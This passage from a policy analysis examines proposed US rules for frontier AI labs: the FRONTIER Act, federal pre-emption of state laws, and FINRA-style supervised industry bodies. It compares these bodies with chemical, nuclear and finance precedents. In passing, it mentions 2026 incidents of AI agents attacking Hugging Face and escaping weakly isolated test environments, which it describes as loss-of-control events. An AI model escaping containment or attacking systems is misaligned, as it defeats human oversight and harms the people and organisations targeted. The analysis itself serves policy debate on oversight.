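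AI Central gives no figures for these costs, so the $10 million used here is hypothetical. A developer that only just reaches the FRONTIER Act's second tier spends about $333 million a year on AI, and one that only just reaches the third spends about $3.3 billion. If compliance cost each of them $10 million a year, it would take 3% of the smaller budget and 0.3% of the larger. The smaller company would bear a proportionally heavier burden, as critics say, but 3% is unlikely to drive it out of business. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin defends the bill because its heavier duties fall on a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone.

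The reply works less well for open weights. Size thresholds protect small open-weight developers from audits, but a stop order is a poor fit for any model that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but it would not retrieve the copies. Officials worried about an open model would therefore want to act before release, and an approval regime would burden open developers much more than companies that can switch off a service. Under the bill, releasing weights would already require a new risk report if the release changed the model's catastrophic risk enough. Some of the unequal burden comes from the technology and would remain under any rule that accounted for irreversible releases.

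#### Slow rules and thin agencies

Laws become outdated, and the people who enforce them may know less than the companies they supervise. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 law in which Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents count. The FRONTIER Act could have the same problem because it leaves "loss of control" undefined.

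Supporters answer that Congress can set the aim and let an agency update the details. The bill does this for safety frameworks, whose minimum requirements the under secretary must review every year. But the under secretary may only raise, not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds for coverage. If developers learned to build dangerous models with 10^25 FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. ARI proposes that the regulator adjust the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

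Much of the argument about expertise depends on funding. CAISI works with about $10 million a year. The Great American AI Act, the larger draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, would authorise $100 million a year for it, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The FRONTIER Act gives the main duties to the new under secretary but raises money only through a fee to run the register of developers. Licensed verifiers could supply some of the missing skill, but ARI says no healthy market for them exists. It expects the government to be able to keep deep expertise but struggle with the volume of work, which is a reasonable division if the expertise is funded.

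#### China

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned in June that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". She was objecting to differing state laws, although people often use the first half of the sentence to argue against regulation in general. She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and said in July that staying ahead requires both guardrails and innovation.

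The objection is stronger against the stricter proposals. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months. A final stop order of 90 days would use up a quarter to a half of that for the one model it covered, while other American labs carried on. The Sanders and Casar pause would cover all the American labs and last until Congress created an agency. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, and it had still not had a House floor vote by mid-September, so a pause that depends on Congress could plausibly outlast the whole lead. Its supporters would reply that a lead is worth little in a race to build something nobody can control. That reply depends on how likely loss of control is. Amodei takes the risk seriously but still rejects a full pause.

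Reports and audits take far less time. A lab can file an incident report within 72 hours without stopping training, so the argument that regulation would help China catch up is weak against these duties, which have the widest support.

### Whether federal law should override the states

Pre-emption allows a federal statute to override state laws on the same subject. Disagreement over pre-emption has delayed federal AI rules at least as much as disagreement over the rules themselves.

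In December 2025 an executive order told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and that the effort stalled in the courts. On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but still allowed them to regulate how people use AI.

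*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology industry associations among the Act's supporters. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen opposed it. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called pre-empting state laws a "generational mistake", because state legislators had acted on technology while Congress stalled. Some conservatives also objected. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called pre-emption a "non-starter".

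The sponsors then split the draft. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the rules for frontier labs became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its pre-emption clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause is narrower than the June version, but it has no expiry date.

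States would keep their general laws, so California could continue its lawsuit against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. Federal law would restore much of what the states lost, because the bill copies New York's 72-hour deadline and much of Illinois's audit requirement, and its daily fines could soon exceed both states' penalties. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties.

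The drafting leaves two problems. The clause forbids "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a court might ask whether an existing state law imposes a new one. The second, more serious problem is that pre-emption would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and the government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. For some months, developers might have neither state nor federal duties on those points. Delaying the clause until the federal duties began would close this gap without undermining the aim of a single standard.

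Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The redraft would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The version most likely to satisfy Democrats could therefore lose its leading Republican, although it would need four Republican votes in the Senate.

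Under a federal floor, labs would face several sets of rules, which Houchin and the industry groups want to avoid. For now those rules differ little between states, so the burden looks modest, but it would grow if the states diverged. Democrats will control 30 governorships next year, six more than before, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

Congress also hasn't settled who should lead on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper is pushing for a single committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said the idea made no sense, but he also said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, the subject of the FRONTIER Act. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argues that her party can't wait until 2028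 to deliver. According to the National Law Review, many of the proposals may not become law before then, and it advises companies to keep complying with state laws in the meantime.

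## Industry bodies that write binding rules under supervision

The main bills in Congress would leave safety standards to officials and licensed verifiers. The labs could instead write the rules together through a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO), under a statute that makes the rules binding and lets a government agency approve, change or reject them. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. Congress has also used the model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

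Supporters expect rules that bind every lab to ease the competitive pressure behind the race argument. They also expect an industry body to draw on lab employees' knowledge of their models, some of which officials don't have. With industry funding, it could pay engineers about $1 million a year, the benchmark Thomas uses. A hundred engineers at that salary would cost ten times CAISI's entire budget. A statute could also exempt the body from antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves. Other industries have tried similar bodies for decades, with very uneven results.

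### Chemicals: codes without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation worldwide. In 1989 the main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and the handling of their products. During the 1990s they mostly assessed their own compliance, and the association seems to have expelled no company for breaking the codes.

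Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000. They followed about 3,600 American plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic releases that federal law required each plant to report by how poisonous they were, then estimated how much pollution was normal for a plant of the same size in the same industry. Members' plants did not improve faster than non-members' on this measure, and in some tests they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector had also been more likely to join.

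The comparison with non-members matters because emissions were falling across the industry, so a study of members alone would have made the programme look like a success. But firms chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the data could not show. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in 2013 and got a result less favourable to the programme, estimating that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it. But in a companion study they estimated that membership cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and gets into the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

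The lack of penalties may also explain which firms joined. In a 2003 comparison of four trade-association programmes, Lenox and Jennifer Nash found that the one with a credible threat of expulsion did not attract dirtier firms in this way.

### Nuclear power: peer review with a regulator behind it

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other plants visits each site, watches how staff work and grades the plant. Management gets a confidential report.

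INPO's standards do not have the force of law and no agency approves them, so Thomas (2026) classes it as an unsupervised body in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. INPO's reviews still mattered to the companies, for reasons the political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book on the organization. Executives believed that one more serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. They also heard each other's grades at an annual meeting, so a badly run plant embarrassed its chief executive in front of peers who had good reason to be angry.

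Reactor owners also face financial pressure. The industry's insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires every reactor owner to help pay for an accident at someone else's reactor if the damage exceeds that plant's insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could also close a plant, and one case suggests that INPO depended on this power. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owning company's directors, and the company's top executives soon left.

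INPO's effect is hard to measure. American plants became much more reliable over the following decades, but the NRC tightened its own rules during the same period. Since every operator joined, nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. Both INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

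### Finance: binding rules, and what they missed

FINRA is much closer to what people propose for AI. More than 3,000 brokerage firms must belong to it, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises it. FINRA drafts the rules. Minor changes take effect when FINRA publishes them, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Larger changes first need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them.

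FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected breaches. The penalties include fines, repayment to customers, suspension and a permanent bar from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

This structure has failed to prevent some serious misconduct. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz studied price quotes for 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, a market that FINRA's predecessor then ran. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares they almost never used an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between the buying and selling price at 25 cents or more, which raised the question of whether dealers were tacitly colluding against their customers. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the industry body had failed to police its members, and made it spend $100 million on policing them better. Thomas reports that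 the SEC also responded to the scandal by requiring a more diverse board with seats for the public.

Bernie Madoff's brokerage firm was a FINRA member while he ran the largest known Ponzi scheme through a separate advisory business, over which FINRA had no authority. The SEC had authority over that business but missed the fraud despite repeated warnings, so government supervision does not guarantee that fraud will be caught.

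Everyday misconduct is better documented. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public records to study every American financial adviser from 2005 to 2015, and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. About half of the offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. The study shows that an SRO can make offences public and still leave many offenders at work, though it does not show what would have happened without FINRA.

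### What gave the rules force

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Condition of belonging to a trade group that a company could leave | Every US nuclear operator | Compulsory for brokerage firms |
| Inspection | Mostly by the company itself | Teams that include engineers from other plants | FINRA's own examiners |
| Cost of a breach | Little in practice | A poor grade in front of peers, dearer insurance, and the NRC in the background | Fines, suspension or a permanent bar |
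| Exposure to another member's accident | Some harm to reputation | Shared costs, and a risk to every reactor | Usually small |

The three cases suggest a pattern, though they are too few to show which condition matters most. The programme that lacked outside inspection and penalties did not reduce pollution. INPO had no legal power but seems to have done fairly well, probably because its members feared both the regulator and one another's mistakes. FINRA's members have less to fear from one another's failures, and FINRA relies more on legal penalties.

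The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, so on these conditions it is closer to Responsible Care than to the other two. The promised external auditors would improve on self-assessment if they are independent.

Frontier labs share some risk, since a disaster at one could lead to strict laws for all of them. But they compete for the same customers and staff, and an accident at one could increase another's sales. Most American utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so their engineers could help another company's plant without helping a competitor. A lab also has more to lose than a utility did by opening its methods to another company's engineers. Peer review on INPO's model would therefore probably need reviewers who work for the industry body itself.

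### Four designs for AI

Thomas's April proposal builds on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. He says every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to it. Congress would create a supervising agency and make membership compulsory for companies above certain levels of compute, revenue or research spending. The Forum would draft rules on catastrophic risks, and the agency would approve them. Each company would get a seat on the board, alongside independent directors.

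Thomas gives the example of a new model that scores above a set threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk. The lab would then have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, the lab would have to add safeguards or not release the model. If the lab released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. The agency might be able to sue if the Forum did nothing.

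His July design is more detailed and changes some of this. Any company with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP or more would have to join, and the supervisor would control that threshold because existing members would have an interest in where it fell. He no longer wants a permanent seat for every company. Members would elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. FINRA's board has a similar balance, with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the body missed the supervisor's deadline for writing a rule, the supervisor could write its own.

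The July design would also require models that only the developer uses to pass safety tests before deployment. Examiners would review training and data selection too, so they could have criticised the weak isolation of OpenAI's test environment before July. The body could license safety officers inside the labs, who could report risks directly to its board. Staff such as the three OpenAI dismissed in October would then have a recognised channel, although Thomas does not describe any protection against dismissal.

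Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them. Cloud companies could not offer a closed foreign model until the body had certified it. The supervisor would keep a register of cleared open-weight models, and anyone deploying one would have to attest that they had not weakened its safeguards. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still get an unapproved model.

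Dean Ball's 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes voluntary membership. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and developers who opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. If the government withdrew a body's authority after one member's safety lapse, every member would lose the protection. This would recreate by law some of the shared exposure that INPO's members had naturally. Thomas objects that the scheme also allows specialised bodies with few members, which would have little peer pressure. The protection would not have applied to the 2026 incidents, because no customer was misusing the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

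Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators. Each developer would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's targets, but they might also compete by being lenient, so officials would have to check their work. Thomas thinks this would force the government to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the private ones. California's SB 813 was a similar but voluntary scheme.

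| Proposal | Who joins | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April 2026 | Every lab above set levels of compute, revenue or research spending | The Frontier Model Forum, with an agency's approval | The Forum, with the agency as a backstop | A fine, suspension of the model or, in extreme cases, a ban on operating |
| Thomas, July 2026 | Every company with a model of at least 10^26 FLOP | The body's technical staff, then its board and the agency | Separate enforcement staff | Extra tests or monitoring from the body; large fines or suspension from the agency |
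| Ball's private governance | Labs that choose to | Private bodies authorised by the government | The same bodies | Loss of protection from lawsuits |
| Regulatory markets | Every developer, by hiring a licensed regulator | The government sets outcomes; private regulators choose methods | The private regulators, with the government checking them | No approval to deploy |

### A dozen members and their influence

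FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have about twelve, each with great political influence. Thomas acknowledges this problem but also sees an advantage, because a supervisor can watch a dozen labs closely and a fraud like Madoff's could not go unnoticed among them. INPO has a few dozen member companies, which also suggests that a small body can work.

However, the small number of labs makes the threat of the largest penalty less believable. FINRA can bar a minor broker with little effect on anybody else, but shutting down a lab whose models run inside thousands of other businesses would be far more disruptive, and the lab would know it. Enforcement is therefore likely to rely mostly on the lighter penalties in Thomas's July design.

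A small membership also affects funding and voting. If twelve labs paid equal fees, each would provide about 8% of the budget, and the body would be vulnerable to threats to withhold payment. Thomas would avoid this by charging companies that sell compute, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Giving each of the twelve labs a seat would require 14 or 15 independent governors, for a board of 26 or 27, which is one reason he prefers elections.

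Thomas's method of choosing independent governors is a weak point. He wants independent governors whom the industry respects, so a candidate would need a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the independent ones. But if there were ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate they expected to be strict, and over several years they could shape the independent side of the board. The odd-eighths case is a reason to worry about this. A simple change would be to give the industry a say in nominations but no veto.

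Thomas is less concerned that established labs would use the rules to keep out newcomers, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train. This argument would be weaker if the threshold fell far enough to cover smaller developers.

### Immature standards

No test yet establishes whether a frontier model is safe enough, and a self-regulatory organization (SRO) would not by itself supply one. Thomas responds that Congress would only have to build the structure, and the people who understand the models best could work out the details and update them. Small changes to a benchmark could take effect at once.

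This is a good answer to the problem of speed but only a partial answer to the problem of knowledge. INPO's reviewers could compare a plant with well-run plants, and FINRA's examiners check a firm's records against written rules. Examiners at a lab could do something similar for the security of weights, the isolation of test environments, monitoring and incident reports, where ordinary computer security already offers standards. They would have much less basis for judging whether a model's safeguards against a new kind of attack were adequate, and the members might adopt whatever most of them already do. An SRO could reasonably begin with rules in the areas that already have standards and leave rules on safeguards until testing improves.

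### Cato's warning about federal control

The Cato Institute, which welcomed the White House accord, accepts that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier AI. It objects to an AI version of FINRA because of the history of self-regulation in the securities industry. When Congress set up federal securities regulation in 1934, it left stock exchanges to govern themselves. SEC chairman William O. Douglas said the government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The exchanges' shortcomings led Congress to expand the SEC's powers in 1975, and private rules and penalties came under increasing federal review.

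Under the Constitution, Congress also cannot give a private body coercive power unless a government agency keeps the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could stop a lab from releasing a model would face the same objection, and adding supervision to meet it would bring the delays that self-regulation is supposed to avoid.

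Cato would split the job between several private bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all evaluators. Private experts could write standards, test and audit, but an agency would make or promptly review any decision to fine a lab, compel evidence or block a model.

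The two sides are closer on penalties than they appear, since Thomas's July design also reserves suspensions and large fines for the supervisor. Cato argues persuasively that Congress should set deadlines for review in advance and keep coercion in public hands. The split into specialised bodies is harder to defend. Cato counts loss of control among the main risks but suggests no agency to supervise it, even though most of the 2026 incidents were of that kind. A single escape can also involve several of these bodies. Qualified evaluators are already so scarce that METR works for several labs, so even one body would be hard to staff, let alone competing ones.

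Federal control has also not clearly failed. Cato itself says some of the shift in finance was justified, and the odd-eighths scandal came two decades after the 1975 reform, so the problem there was too little supervision. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator industry funding, higher pay and faster procedures. He prefers an SRO because Congress has never given an ordinary agency that combination but has repeatedly given it to SROs. He adds that a private board may be better protected from political pressure, since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

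### What the White House has decided

The idea came close to adoption in the summer of 2026. Deutscher's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported the proposal on 14 July. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write the government's version, which would have answered to the SEC. According to 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, it was still unclear what the body would test and what role the SEC would play. Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly praised Hassabis's plan. On 23 July, the headline of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* presented the outcome as nearly settled.

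Trump did not go ahead. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story that relies on unnamed sources, reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang each told him they worried about who would sit on the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three men run companies that would have been subject to the rules or that sell chips to such companies, but Thomas's design also tries to address the worry about concentrated power.

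The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight or published enforcement powers. It would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify auditors. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations.

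This plan cites FINRA as a model but omits compulsory membership and a supervisor, the features that gave FINRA its power. Timing is also a problem, because the first auditors under the White House accord may be in place before anyone can certify them.

Bessent has also resisted the incentive in Ball's scheme, a shield from liability. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* quotes him telling a House committee in September that labs should not get "a blank check on liability". He was talking about the labs' requests for waivers, not about Ball's paper, but he would resist a shield in return for certification too. In October he called on the industry to police itself, three months after reports that he had helped to design a regulator for it.

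The decision could still change when Trump's AI task force reports on the risks and on what responsibility the federal government should have. It has 120 days to do so, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Stan (2026) reported the start on 16 October in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Even if the task force favoured a supervised body, the president could set up only part of it. Thomas suggests that he could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version, free from antitrust liability, and make federal contracts depend on following its standards. Compulsory membership and rules that bind every lab would need an act of Congress.
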